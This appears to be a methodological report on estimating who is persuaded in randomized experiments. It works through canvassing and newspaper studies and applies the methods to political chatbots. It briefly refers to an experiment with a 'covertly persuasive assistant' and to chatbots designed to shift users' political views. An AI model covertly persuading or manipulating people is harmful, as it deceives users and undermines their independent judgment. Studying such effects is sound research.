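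Average *X* among mobilised compliers = Δ(*XY*) ÷ Δ(*Y*),

where Δ stands for the average in the nudged arm minus the average in the un-nudged arm. Researchers have to measure *X* before the nudge, or the nudge might change it. They can describe always types by making the same comparison among unexposed people who reach the target outcome, and never types by making it among exposed people who do not.

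These formulas extend a weighting method that the economist Alberto Abadie published in 2003. Abadie gave each person in an experiment a weight, called kappa, such that weighted averages over the whole sample describe compliers alone:

κ = 1 − *T*(1 − *Z*) ÷ P(*Z* = 0) − (1 − *T*)*Z* ÷ P(*Z* = 1).

If half the sample is nudged, kappa is +1 for nudged users and un-nudged non-users, and −1 for everyone else. In the invented experiment, 600 nudged users and 800 un-nudged non-users get +1. Some of them are always-takers and never-takers, but the −1 weights on the 200 un-nudged users and 400 nudged non-users cancel these out. The weights add up to 800, the number of compliers (400 in each arm).

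Yu's Theorem 3.2 goes a step further and describes each of the three response types among compliers. Comey, Eng and Pei (2022), in *Supercompliers*, reached much the same result independently while studying who benefits from being offered a programme. Their supercompliers are the mobilised compliers of this report: people who take up the programme because of the offer and do better because they took it up. They find them with a weight called pi, which starts from kappa and removes the other two types:

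π = κ − κ₀*Y* − κ₁(1 − *Y*),

where κ₀ = (1 − *T*)(1 − *Z*) ÷ P(*Z* = 0) − (1 − *T*)*Z* ÷ P(*Z* = 1) and κ₁ = *TZ* ÷ P(*Z* = 1) − *T*(1 − *Z*) ÷ P(*Z* = 0). The term with κ₀ picks out compliers who reach the outcome without exposure, and the term with κ₁ picks out those who do not reach it even with exposure. In the invented experiment, the weights for these two groups add up to 240 and 480. Taking both from 800 leaves 80, or 40 mobilised compliers in each arm.

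With arms of equal size, the weights are:

| Group | Kappa | Pi if voted yes | Pi if did not vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudged, used the chatbot | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Nudged, did not use it | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Not nudged, used the chatbot | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Not nudged, did not use it | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Pi is the same whether or not a person used the chatbot. If the assumptions hold, researchers can therefore describe the mobilised compliers without knowing who was exposed. They would still need exposure data to say what fraction of compliers were mobilised.

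Researchers can estimate the shares more precisely than they can describe the people who were mobilised. To find a share, they divide by the first stage, which was 29.3 points for the canvassers. To describe the people mobilised, they divide by the assignment effect, which was only about 2.3 points. When the assignment effect is this small, researchers may be able to estimate how many people a message moved but not what those people were like.

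### Whom the canvassers moved

Yu used this method to ask how many of each type had voted in the presidential election of 2000, a year before the canvassing:

| Group | Voted in 2000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always types among compliers | 95.4% | 91.4 to 99.4 |
| Mobilised types among compliers | 88.5% | 71.5 to 100 |
| Never types among compliers | 51.1% | 48.8 to 53.4 |
| All compliers | 67.4% | 65.7 to 69.1 |

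The mobilised types resemble the always types far more than they resemble the never types. They seem to have been people who voted in a presidential election but would have skipped a local one without a reminder. Yu suggests that a visit makes voting slightly easier, which makes a difference only to people who were already close to voting.

Canvassing mobilised about 10% of the compliers who had voted in 2000 and about 3% of those who had not. The second figure could be zero, because the interval for the share of mobilised compliers who had voted in 2000 reaches 100%.

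The 88.5% figure is uncertain. Yu separately estimates that 60.3% of the compliers who would not vote without a visit had voted in 2000. Under the assumptions, this group consists of the mobilised and never types, whose figures in the table average 55.3%. The gap is within sampling error, but if both the 60.3% and the figure for never types were right, more than 100% of the mobilised types must have voted in 2000. The data support the claim that canvassing moved regular voters more than habitual abstainers, but they aren't good enough to give a precise percentage.

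Compliers also differed from the people whom the canvassers missed. Their 67.4% compares with about 58% for the rest of the sample, a gap of nine points. Yu considers the compliers' figure quite close to the 60.8% for the whole sample, but the whole sample includes the compliers. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the cities, because canvassers reached more people in some than in others. The gap also fits what Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun say in *Getting Out the Vote* about earlier mobilisation experiments, in which people who answered the door or the phone were older and had voted more often than those who did not.

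In Bridgeport, Yu looked at party instead. Democrats made up 53.9% of the 1,806 voters there, but an estimated 81.3% of the mobilised compliers, the people who voted because a canvasser reached them. That would mean a non-partisan script disproportionately brought out Democrats in a low-turnout school board election. Yu calculates that the visits brought out about 28 additional Democrats at $1,066 each, assuming $3,000 in fixed costs and $30 per voter.

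The 95% interval for the estimated Democratic share of the mobilised, 81.3%, runs from 43.7 to 100%, and the Anderson-Rubin interval starts even lower, at 34.7%. The estimate is based on about 35 mobilised people in the canvassed group, and no one can identify them individually. They may have been overwhelmingly Democratic or less Democratic than the city's voters as a whole. The cost per additional Democrat is at least as uncertain, because the mobilised share in Bridgeport could be as low as 3.3%, a quarter of the estimate, which would make that cost about four times as high.

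Sampling error is not the only risk. Comey and colleagues show what happens to the description if a message also demobilises some compliers. The estimate then equals

*m* + *ξ*(*m* − *d*),

where *m* is the average characteristic of the mobilised, *d* is that of the demobilised, and *ξ* is the number of demobilised compliers divided by the net number of people the nudge moved. Suppose that canvassing had put off 0.5% of the sample, and that half of those people had voted in 2000. The true figure for the mobilised types would then be about 82% instead of 88.5%. There is no bias if the two groups are alike, and it stays small if few people are demobilised. A chatbot that moved nearly as many people away from a view as towards it would make *ξ* very large, and the formula could then return almost anything.

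Comey and colleagues applied their method to an experiment on saving, in which a bank offered migrants from El Salvador living around Washington, D.C., accounts they could share with someone at home. The people who opened a shared account and saved in it because of the offer were nearly three times as likely as the whole sample to have had savings at the bank already. As with canvassing, the offer mostly moved people who were already partway to doing what it encouraged. When the bank also promoted an account in the migrant's name alone, those who saved in it had slightly less in savings beforehand than average, though that difference could be due to chance. The published version, also called *Supercompliers* (Comey, Eng and colleagues, 2026), replaces this example with two experiments on job training.

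### Free copies of The Washington Post

In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) surveyed 3,347 households in one Virginia county before the state's November 2005 election for governor. All the households said they took neither *The Washington Post* nor the more conservative *Washington Times*. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive ten free weeks of the *Post*, ten free weeks of the *Times*, or neither paper, as a control group. In the week after the election, they reached 1,081 people again and asked how they had voted. After adjustment for people's earlier answers, the *Post* raised the share voting for the Democrat by 7.2 percentage points.

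Jun and Lee took the *Post* and control groups and counted people as exposed if they said that they read a newspaper at least several times a week. The target outcome is a vote for the Democrat, so people who stayed at home count with those who voted for someone else. After dropping incomplete answers, 701 people remained:

| Group | Voted Democratic | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free *Post*, reads a newspaper | 68 | 93 | 161 |
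| Free *Post*, does not | 31 | 94 | 125 |
| No subscription, reads a newspaper | 77 | 130 | 207 |
| No subscription, does not | 46 | 162 | 208 |

The free *Post* subscription raised regular reading from 49.9 to 56.3%, so only 6.4% of the sample were compliers, people who read regularly because of the subscription. It raised the Democratic vote by 5.0 points, from 29.6 to 34.6%. Dividing 5.0 by 6.4 gives a mobilised share of 78% of compliers. Non-readers who voted Democratic made up 11.1% of the control group and 10.8% of the *Post* group, which implies that about 4% of compliers were always types, who would have voted Democratic either way. Readers who did not vote Democratic made up 31.3% of the control group and 32.5% of the *Post* group, which implies that the remaining 19% were never types, who would not have voted Democratic either way.

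At face value, the cell counts imply that reading a newspaper persuaded 78% of compliers to vote Democratic. They also imply that 96% of compliers were open to persuasion, so the local persuasion rate is 81%. The older approximation uses the share of the control group that did not vote Democratic, 70.4%, as the share of compliers open to persuasion. It gives an impossible 110% here because 70.4% is less than the share of compliers who were persuaded.

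These estimates rest on only about 18 compliers in the *Post* group. If one more of that group's non-readers had voted for the Democrat, the estimated share of always types would have been negative. The standard error of the 6.4-point first stage is 3.8 points, so the data don't rule out that the subscriptions had no effect on regular reading. Because the sample was small, Jun and Lee reported 80% intervals instead of the usual 95%. The interval for the local persuasion rate still runs from 12 to 100%, and the interval for the mobilised share runs from 0 to 100%.

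Jun and Lee draw a different lesson, that compliers can be very unlike everyone else. They calculate that the persuasion rate for the whole sample must lie between 7% and 63%, which is below the 81% estimate for compliers. The ceiling exists because almost a third of the sample read a newspaper and still did not vote Democratic, and under monotone response these people cannot be persuaded. Compliers could be much easier to persuade, because the free subscription brought them news they were not otherwise getting. But the intervals for the two rates overlap widely, so these data illustrate a possible difference but do not establish one.

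The measure of exposure is also a problem. It counts people as exposed if they read any newspaper several times a week, which half of the control group did even though almost none of them took the *Post*. Someone in the *Post* group who already read another paper that often is therefore an always-taker, even though the free subscription gave her the *Post* as well. Someone who read the *Post* only on Sundays counts as unexposed. If the *Post* swayed either of these readers, the exclusion restriction fails, and the formula attributes their changed votes to the 6.4% who are compliers. This could explain at least part of the 78%.

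The opposite choice is to count everyone who received the *Post* as exposed. Gerber and colleagues estimate that the free subscriptions raised receipt of the paper by about 92 percentage points. Dividing the same 5.0 extra votes per hundred people by that increase implies that about 5% of compliers were mobilised. These compliers include nearly everybody, whereas the 78% applies only to the few people who took up regular reading. Changing the definition of exposure changed the answer about fifteenfold, while the number of extra Democratic votes stayed the same.

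The *Times* endorsed the Republican, yet people who received it were also 6.0 points more likely to vote for the Democrat. Gerber and colleagues suggest that both papers carried plenty of news that was bad for Republicans that autumn, or that the similarity between their effects was chance. Whatever the reason, a researcher who had assumed monotone response from the paper's slant, meaning that the *Times* turned nobody towards the Democrat, would probably have been wrong.

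### From doorsteps and newspapers to chatbots

Chatbot researchers can measure exposure better than Gerber and colleagues, who knew which households received a newspaper but not who read it. A chatbot's logs record who opened it, when, and how many messages they sent. Researchers still have to decide how much use counts as exposure. If they count only people who sent at least ten messages, but five were enough to change someone's vote, they will wrongly classify that person as unexposed. It is safer to set the threshold at the least use that could plausibly matter, though the mobilised share will then be an average over brief and long conversations. Logs also miss the use of other chatbots, so someone in the control group who asks ChatGPT the same questions on her own account will look unexposed.

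People choose whether to use a chatbot, just as voters in the 2001 canvassing experiment chose whether to open the door. Those who respond to an invitation may already be more interested in politics. Researchers can check this by surveying everyone before sending the invitations and then describing the compliers and the mobilised among them, as Yu did with voting records. They will need large samples, because even with almost 19,000 voters and a first stage of 29 points, the mobilised share in the canvassing data could be anywhere between 3.5 and 12.3%. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant had a first stage of 51 points, which helps, but a small effect on votes would still be hard to study.

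The main difference is that a chatbot gives each user different answers, depending on what they ask and how they reply, whereas canvassers worked from a script and every subscriber to the *Post* received the same news. If the mobilised voters in Bridgeport really were mostly Democrats, it was probably because Democrats responded more to the same few sentences. If a chatbot mobilised mostly Democrats, they might have been easier to persuade, or the chatbot might have given them better arguments. Researchers would have to read the conversations to find out which.

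## What can be known when the assumptions are weakened

A canvasser's reminder rarely turns anyone against voting, but a chatbot that answers every user differently could push some of them away from the view it argues for. Researchers who doubt monotone response, or one of the other assumptions, can drop it and report the range of shares that still fits their data. The ends of that range are its bounds. What researchers can learn from the invented rent-control experiment, for example, depends on what they assume:

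| Assumptions | What researchers can work out | Result in the invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random nudge only | Effect of the invitation on chatbot use and on votes | 40 points more use, 4 points more yes votes |
| Random nudge, exclusion restriction, no defiers | Share of compliers, their yes-rates with and without the chatbot, bounds on each response type | 40% are compliers; 30% of them vote yes without the chatbot and 40% with it; between 10 and 40% are mobilised |
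| All of these and monotone response | Exact share of each response type among compliers | 30% always, 10% mobilised, 60% never |

### Bounds without monotone response

Let *p*₀ be the share of compliers who vote yes without the chatbot, *p*₁ the share who vote yes with it, and *d* the share whom the chatbot demobilises. Compliers who vote yes without the chatbot are either always types or demobilised types, so the always share is *p*₀ − *d*. Compliers who vote yes with it are either always types or mobilised types, so the mobilised share is *p*₁ − *p*₀ + *d*. The never types make up the remaining 1 − *p*₁ − *d*.

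None of these shares can be negative, so *d* cannot exceed *p*₀ or 1 − *p*₁. The mobilised share must therefore lie between

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) and min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses them to study the share of people a change makes worse off, here called the demobilised share. He proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, and that an experiment can determine the share exactly only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone in one arm has the same outcome. A larger sample makes the estimates of the two bounds more precise but does not bring the bounds together.

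In the six-city canvassing experiment, 30.2% of compliers would have voted without a visit and 38.1% voted with one. Yu examined what would follow if the visits had put some people off, trying demobilised shares from 10 to 20%. The same arithmetic extends his analysis to the extremes:

| Demobilised | Always | Mobilised | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.2% | 7.9% | 61.9% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 51.9% |
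| 20% | 10.2% | 27.9% | 41.9% |
| 30.2% | 0% | 38.1% | 31.7% |

The mobilised share could therefore be anything from 7.9 to 38.1%. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 3.5 to 40%. The local persuasion rate, which leaves out people who would have voted anyway, could be anything from 11.3 to 54.6%.

Monotone response, the assumption that canvassing stopped nobody from voting, always gives the lowest mobilised share that fits the data and the highest share who would have voted anyway. If canvassing did put some people off, it must also have mobilised more people than Yu's main estimate implies, because turnout among the compliers rose by 7.9 points overall. About one in five of the canvassed voters voted because of the visit if canvassing demobilised nobody, and nearly half did if it demobilised 10% of compliers.

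The top of the range is hardly believable because the visits would have to have stopped every complier who was going to vote from voting, while persuading 38.1% of all compliers to vote who otherwise would not have. A sensitivity analysis like Yu's is more useful than the bare bounds because readers can choose the row they find credible. Someone who thinks a polite reminder deters at most 1% of the people who hear it from voting would conclude that canvassing mobilised between 7.9 and 8.9% of them.

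The bounds are much narrower when few people would reach the target outcome without exposure, because a message can only demobilise people who would otherwise have reached it. In Bridgeport, where 11.1% of compliers would have voted without a visit, the mobilised share lies between 13.9 and 25.0%. Chatbot researchers can narrow their bounds by recruiting people who initially oppose the measure. If only 5% of them would come to support it without the chatbot, the mobilised share can be at most 5 points higher than the complier effect, even if the chatbot dissuades all of that 5%.

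### Narrowing the bounds with baseline data

Researchers can also narrow the bounds by using what they knew about people before the nudge. Suppose that half of the compliers in an experiment lean against a measure at the start and half lean in favour. The chatbot raises the yes-rate from 5 to 15% among those leaning against and from 90 to 95% among those leaning in favour:

| Compliers | Yes without chatbot | Yes with chatbot | Mobilised, lowest | Mobilised, highest |
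|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning against | 5% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Leaning in favour | 90% | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| Both, ignoring the leaning | 47.5% | 55% | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| Both, averaging the two groups' bounds | 47.5% | 55% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

If researchers ignore which way people were leaning, the data are consistent with the chatbot having mobilised 52.5% of compliers and demobilised 45%. But 95% of the people leaning in favour vote yes with the chatbot, so it can have demobilised at most 5% of them. Only 5% of the people leaning against would vote yes without it, so it can have demobilised at most 5% of them too. Taking leanings into account therefore narrows the range of possible values from 45 percentage points to 5.

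*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) reviews the statistical results behind this method. Averaging the bounds of separate groups is always valid and never gives wider bounds than analyzing everyone together. The gain can be modest. In a breast cancer study of 192 patients, earlier researchers used the method to bound the share whose outcome depended on the treatment. It lowered the upper limit from 23.7% to 16.8%, but the lower limit stayed at zero. When a study uses a random nudge, researchers should weight each group by its number of compliers.

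The lower limit rises only if the chatbot moves some groups towards yes and others away from it. Suppose it raises the yes-rate from 50 to 60% among Democrats and lowers it from 40 to 30% among an equal number of Republicans. The average effect is zero, and the pooled data are consistent with the chatbot having changed no votes. The separate figures show that it moved at least 10% of the Democrats to yes and at least 10% of the Republicans away from yes, so it changed at least one vote in ten. Researchers who find no average effect from a balanced chatbot like *BallotBot* could look for changed votes this way if their sample is large enough.

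Dividing people too finely leaves too few in each group. Deja cites a simulation of five million people in an experiment and another five million outside it, each described by 15 yes-or-no features. Of the 32,768 possible combinations, only 529 appeared more than 1,300 times in both samples. A survey with dozens of questions would leave most respondents in a group of their own.

Deja's solution is an algorithm that combines respondents into a few groups with similar patterns of choices and outcomes. In simulations with 1,500 people, it narrowed the bounds 80 to 85% as much as full information would have. The algorithm forms the groups using one part of the sample and calculates the bounds using another, because groups chosen to fit the same people's outcomes partly reflect chance. Simple confidence intervals contained the true bound in as few as 78.5% of simulations in some settings, whereas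 split-sample intervals did so in at least 93%.

People's choices also limit how many of them the chatbot could mobilise. Anyone who used the chatbot and did not vote yes cannot be a mobilised type, nor can anyone who voted yes without using it. In the nudged arm of the invented experiment, this excludes 330 users and 180 non-users, so the chatbot could mobilise at most 49% of the whole sample. This limit holds without assuming monotone response or the absence of defiers.

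### When a chatbot might backfire

Researchers need these bounds when monotone response is implausible, as it is for a neutral assistant that gives some users reasons to vote yes and others reasons to vote no. If a chatbot argues against whatever each user believes, as CivicChats can, researchers can redefine the target outcome as ending up on the side the chatbot argued for, but they must record each person's position before the nudge. Monotone response then requires only that the chatbot drives nobody away from the side it argues for.

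Even a chatbot that argues one side to everybody might push some people's views the other way if they distrust it or resent being persuaded. Psychologists call this resentment reactance, an urge to defend one's freedom of opinion when someone seems to threaten it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain read descriptions of political outreach on issues they considered important. The outreach came from either a human or an AI chatbot, and its stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and they judged AI-run outreach more harshly than human outreach. These ratings are consistent with reactance, but the participants only read descriptions, so the experiment does not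 show whether a chatbot would have pushed their views the other way.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two other experiments, which measured the views of 3,208 Americans before and after a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot tried to shift their views, usually against their starting position. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other, xAI's Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics. Some participants first read a warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

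Unwarned participants moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the Grok study, telling participants which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested messages about political bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that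 party. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' position over three rounds of conversation with each participant.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among participants who saw no message and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% reduction in persuasion. A milder version reduced persuasion by 23%. A general note that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts had almost no effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked well, but they warned that a chatbot might be trying to manipulate the reader. The results may differ because people discount a source more when they suspect its motives than when they expect it to make mistakes.

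In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, participants who had seen the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, but they were not noticeably more dismissive. Only 22.1% of them completely abandoned the mistaken view, compared with 34.4% of the group that saw no message. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds apply here too, with the message as the exposure. They imply that between 12.3% and 34.4% of participants would have completely abandoned the view without the message but not with it.

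On average, participants in both experiments still moved towards the chatbot's side after a warning, but less far. A person who resists a chatbot and keeps her view is a never type, which is compatible with monotone response. The assumption fails only for people who would have changed their minds on their own but kept their views because of the chatbot.

The experiments cannot rule out that some people reacted in this way, because an average can conceal them and neither experiment included a group that had no conversation. People who start with strong views often give milder answers when asked again, so part of the change may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, although their comparison of warned and unwarned participants is. The people most annoyed by a warning may also have left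 early. In the Grok study, 11.6% of participants who saw the most specific warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 7.9% of unwarned participants, but this difference could be due to chance.

### When the nudge itself changes votes

The exclusion restriction fails if an invitation influences people who ignore it. An email that reads "Ask our chatbot how Proposition 33 would lower rents" contains an argument that people can read without clicking. If the email alone raised everyone's yes-rate by 2 points in the invented experiment, it would account for 20 of the 40 extra votes in the nudged arm, and the chatbot would have mobilised 5% of compliers instead of 10%.

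Dividing by the first stage magnifies errors of this kind. A direct effect of 1 point adds 2.5 points to the estimated mobilised share when the first stage is 40 points. With a first stage of 6.4 points, as in the newspaper experiment, the same effect would add almost 16 points. Researchers can reduce the risk of a direct effect by sending the comparison group an email with the same wording about the election but no access to the chatbot.

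Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024), in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance*, work out what researchers can learn if they keep the assumptions that the nudge is random and that there are no defiers, but drop exclusion. The assignment effect is then a weighted average of the nudge's direct effect on always-takers, its direct effect on never-takers, and its total effect on compliers, through exposure and otherwise. Researchers still know how many compliers there are, but they can no longer attribute the whole assignment effect to them.

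Exclusion can also fail because "used the chatbot" covers both a single question and an hour of argument. If the invitation leads always-takers to talk for longer, it may change their votes without changing whether they count as exposed. Suppose longer conversations won over 5% of the 200 always-takers in the nudged arm. Those 10 votes would not have come from compliers, so the true mobilised share among compliers would be 7.5%. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant counted people as exposed after one persuasive conversation. Researchers would therefore need to check whether assignment also changed the number of conversations among people who would have had at least one anyway.

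An invitation's wording can matter even if it doesn't mention the measure. If it discloses that the chatbot argues for one side, it acts as a warning, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that this could weaken the chatbot's effect considerably. Always-takers who received the invitation would then respond to the chatbot differently from those who did not, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

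### People put off by the invitation

Researchers can rule out defiers, people who would use the chatbot only if they were not nudged, by giving access only to the nudged arm. This works for a custom-built chatbot with a login, but not for ChatGPT, which anyone can open.

When both arms have access, the share of defiers can be no larger than the share of users in the un-nudged arm or the share of non-users in the nudged arm. In the invented experiment these shares are 20% and 40%, so at most 20% of the sample are defiers. If 5% were defiers, the first stage of 40 points would imply that 45% were compliers. The mobilised share among compliers could then be anything from 8.9%, if the chatbot would persuade no defiers, to 20%, if it would persuade all of them.

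Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, proposes using two differently framed nudges when defiers are likely. Researchers split the sample at random into two experiments, each with its own nudge and its own un-nudged group. One nudge has to produce at least as many compliers as the other and no more defiers, with a strict difference in at least one of them. Researchers then subtract one experiment's results from the other's:

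Two-nudge effect = (assignment effect 1 − assignment effect 2) ÷ (first stage 1 − first stage 2).

Suppose that an invitation from a public library produces 45% compliers and 5% defiers, while the same invitation from a technology company produces 30% compliers and 15% defiers. The chatbot moves 10% of compliers and 20% of defiers to a yes vote, and moves nobody away from one:

| Invitation from | First stage | Assignment effect | Ordinary ratio |
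|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 40 points | 3.5 points | 8.75% |
| Technology company | 15 points | 0 points | 0% |
| Difference between the two | 25 points | 3.5 points | 14% |

In the technology company's experiment, the chatbot appears to have no effect because the votes gained from compliers exactly offset those lost from defiers who stayed away from it. The two-nudge figure of 14% lies between the true effects on compliers and defiers, and it equals the effect on compliers only if both nudges produce the same share of defiers.

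The method replaces one untestable assumption with others. Researchers can measure the two first stages but not how many compliers and defiers produce them, so they have to argue that the framings shift both groups in the required directions. The chatbot must also have the same average effect on each kind of person under either framing. Researchers therefore cannot compare an invitation that warns about persuasion with one that does not, although a warning is an obvious way to create defiers. The estimate is also noisier than the usual one because its numerator is the difference between two assignment effects.

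### Testing the assumptions together

Yu provides a joint test of the random nudge, exclusion, the absence of defiers and monotone response. These assumptions allow nine groups of people, and each count in the experiment combines some of them. For example, the un-nudged non-users who vote yes are the always types among compliers and never-takers. Researchers look for nine non-negative group shares that add up to 100% and reproduce all the observed counts. If no such shares exist, at least one assumption is false.

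Without baseline data, the search succeeds exactly when none of the three estimated shares among compliers is negative. Since chance can make a share slightly negative, Yu measures how far the observed counts are from the nearest set that would fit the assumptions. He compares this distance with the distances in many smaller random subsamples, and rejects the assumptions if it is larger than 95% of those distances. He could not reject the assumptions for the full canvassing data or for Bridgeport alone.

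Passing the test is weak evidence that response is monotone. If the chatbot in the invented experiment mobilised 20% of compliers and demobilised 10%, their yes-rate would still rise from 30% to 40%. The counts could be the same, so the data would pass even though monotone response failed. Baseline data make the test stricter, because the shares then have to be non-negative within every group. A chatbot that won over Democrats and repelled Republicans might pass on the pooled data but would fail among Republicans, if there were enough of them.

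A rejection doesn't show which assumption is false. Kédagni and colleagues reanalysed a published experiment in which researchers randomly provided information, and rejected the combination of random assignment, exclusion and no defiers. When they dropped either exclusion or the absence of defiers, the data no longer contradicted the remaining assumptions. Deciding whether the information had put some people off or had influenced them directly required knowledge of the experiment.

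### From compliers to everyone

The bounds so far mostly describe compliers, but a campaign or regulator may want to know what would happen if everyone used the chatbot. Jun and Lee derive bounds on the persuasion rate for the whole population under all five assumptions. These bounds are still wide because the experiment provides little information about always-takers and never-takers.

In the invented experiment, each arm of 1,000 includes 40 compliers whom the chatbot would persuade. The persuasion rate is lowest if it would persuade no one else. It would then persuade 40 of the 590 people who would not vote yes without it, or 6.8%. The rate is highest if all 110 always-takers who voted yes did so because of the chatbot, and all 220 never-takers who did not vote yes would have done so if they had used it. It would then persuade 370 of 700 people, or 52.9%.

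The range widens further if researchers cannot link each person's chatbot use to her vote:

| What researchers know | Persuasion rate, everyone | Persuasion rate, compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's nudge, use and vote | 6.8% to 52.9% | 14.3% |
| Total use and total votes in each arm, separately | 6.8% to 81.0% | 10% to 100% |
| Total votes in each arm only | 6.8% to 100% | 6.8% to 100% |

The lower limit for everyone stays at 6.8% because it depends only on how each arm voted. A researcher who only wants to show that a chatbot persuades some minimum share of people therefore doesn't need usage logs, which help only with the upper limit and with compliers. Jun and Lee calculate a lower limit of 3.4% for everyone in the six-city canvassing experiment. In the newspaper experiment, separate totals would have raised the upper limit for everyone from 63% to 78%.

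Researchers can learn about more people by varying the strength of the nudge. Yu shows that researchers who offer randomly chosen people different payments to try a chatbot, for example $5 or $20, can estimate the three shares separately for people who respond to $5 and for people who respond only to $20. This requires that raising the payment discourages nobody from trying it. If the nudge could vary continuously and move the share of people using the chatbot from 0 to 100%, Jun and Lee's method would give a single persuasion rate for the whole population. Jun and Lee know of few persuasion studies with a continuous nudge, and their examples use the strength of television and radio signals.

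### Scales and cut-offs

Many chatbot experiments measure support on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes the problem with three outcomes far worse. If the chatbot never lowers anyone's score, a scale with *k* points allows *k*(*k* + 1)/2 pairs of scores without and with the chatbot. The share of compliers with each pair is unknown, and the distributions of compliers' scores without and with the chatbot give only 2*k* − 1 independent equations for these shares. With two points there are three unknowns and three equations, so researchers can solve for the shares. With three points there are six unknowns and five equations, and with 101 points there are 5,151 unknowns and 201 equations.

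Weaker assumptions still give bounds. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) derives them for the share of people who do at least as well with a treatment as without it, and shows that baseline data narrow them. Kallus gives similar bounds for the share who do worse with the treatment, for outcomes measured on any numerical scale.

Researchers who use a cut-off, such as support above 50, to get exact shares lose information about how far people moved and about everyone who moved without crossing it. Suppose support starts out evenly spread between 0 and 95, and the chatbot raises everyone's score by 5 points. Only about 5% of people cross 50. A different chatbot that moved 5% of people from 0 to 100 and left the rest unchanged would have the same average effect and almost the same mobilised share. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing results at several cut-offs, choosing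 the main one in advance so that they can't pick the most impressive result afterwards.

With a cut-off, monotone response needs to hold only at that point. If the cut-off is 50, a chatbot that annoys an opponent so much that her support falls from 30 to 10 does not violate the assumption, because she is below 50 either way. The choice of measure can also change how large an effect appears. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest message about bias reduced average movement on the scale by 28% but the share of people who abandoned their view by 36%.

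Jun and Lee also define a persuasion rate for votes that covers only people who, without the message, would have voted for another side. Researchers can only put bounds on this rate. In the newspaper experiment, its lower bound is 9.8%, compared with 7.1% when the rate also includes people who would have stayed at home.

### When people misreport their votes

Researchers usually learn from a survey whether someone voted yes, and some answers are wrong. If a fraction *q* of people in both arms give the opposite answer at random, the measured assignment effect is 1 − 2*q* times its true size, and the estimated mobilised share shrinks by the same factor. With 10% of answers wrong, the invented experiment would appear to have 8% mobilised compliers instead of 10%. The always share would rise from 30% to 34%, and the never share would fall from 60% to 58%. Users who deny having used the chatbot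 have the opposite effect, making it look more persuasive.

Errors that differ between the arms are a more serious problem. If invited participants guess what the researchers hope to find, and an extra 2% of them falsely report a yes vote, the estimated mobilised share rises by 5 points, to 15%.

Mistakes in the opening survey also matter if researchers use it to exclude people who already support the measure. A supporter who ticks "undecided" by accident stays in the sample, votes yes as she always meant to, and looks like someone who changed her mind without the chatbot's help. Researchers could remove many of these false cases by asking the opening question twice, some days apart, and keeping only people who answer "undecided" or "opposed" both times.

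## Experiments in which every participant talks to the chatbot

Many experiments on AI persuasion first recruit people who agree to take part, and then assign each of them a conversation. If nearly everyone completes the conversation they are assigned, and nobody in the comparison arm can get the persuasive one, everyone is in effect a complier. Researchers then have no always-takers or never-takers to subtract. They need only the share of people who reach the target outcome in the comparison arm, *p*₀, and the share who reach it in the persuasive arm, *p*₁. Under monotone response:

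- Always share = *p*₀
- Mobilised share = *p*₁ − *p*₀
- Never share = 1 − *p*₁

In these experiments, the persuasion rate is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₀), and it applies to the whole sample. The first stage is 100 percentage points, so dividing by it doesn't magnify errors. The results still depend on the assumption of monotone response and on what the comparison arm does instead.

### A neutral conversation as the comparison

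Outside a paid survey, many people turn down a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to each of two arms, and 400 in each would accept a conversation if invited. If the comparison arm gets no chatbot, researchers can't tell which 400 people in it would have accepted. They have to compare the outcomes of everyone in both arms and divide the difference by 40%.

Researchers can avoid this by giving the comparison arm a *placebo conversation*, which has the same invitation and opening screen but covers a neutral topic such as recycling. People decide whether to engage before the content differs, so their decision cannot depend on which arm they are in. The 400 who engage in one arm are therefore the same kinds of people as the 400 who engage in the other, and researchers can compare the two groups directly.

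This also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 40% of those who engage vote yes after the persuasive conversation and 30% after the neutral one, while 45% of those who decline vote yes. The standard error of the mobilised share is about 5.5 points without the placebo and 3.4 points with it. Without a placebo, researchers would need about 2.7 times as many invitations to get the same precision. Both arms also receive the same invitation, so its wording cannot create a difference between them.

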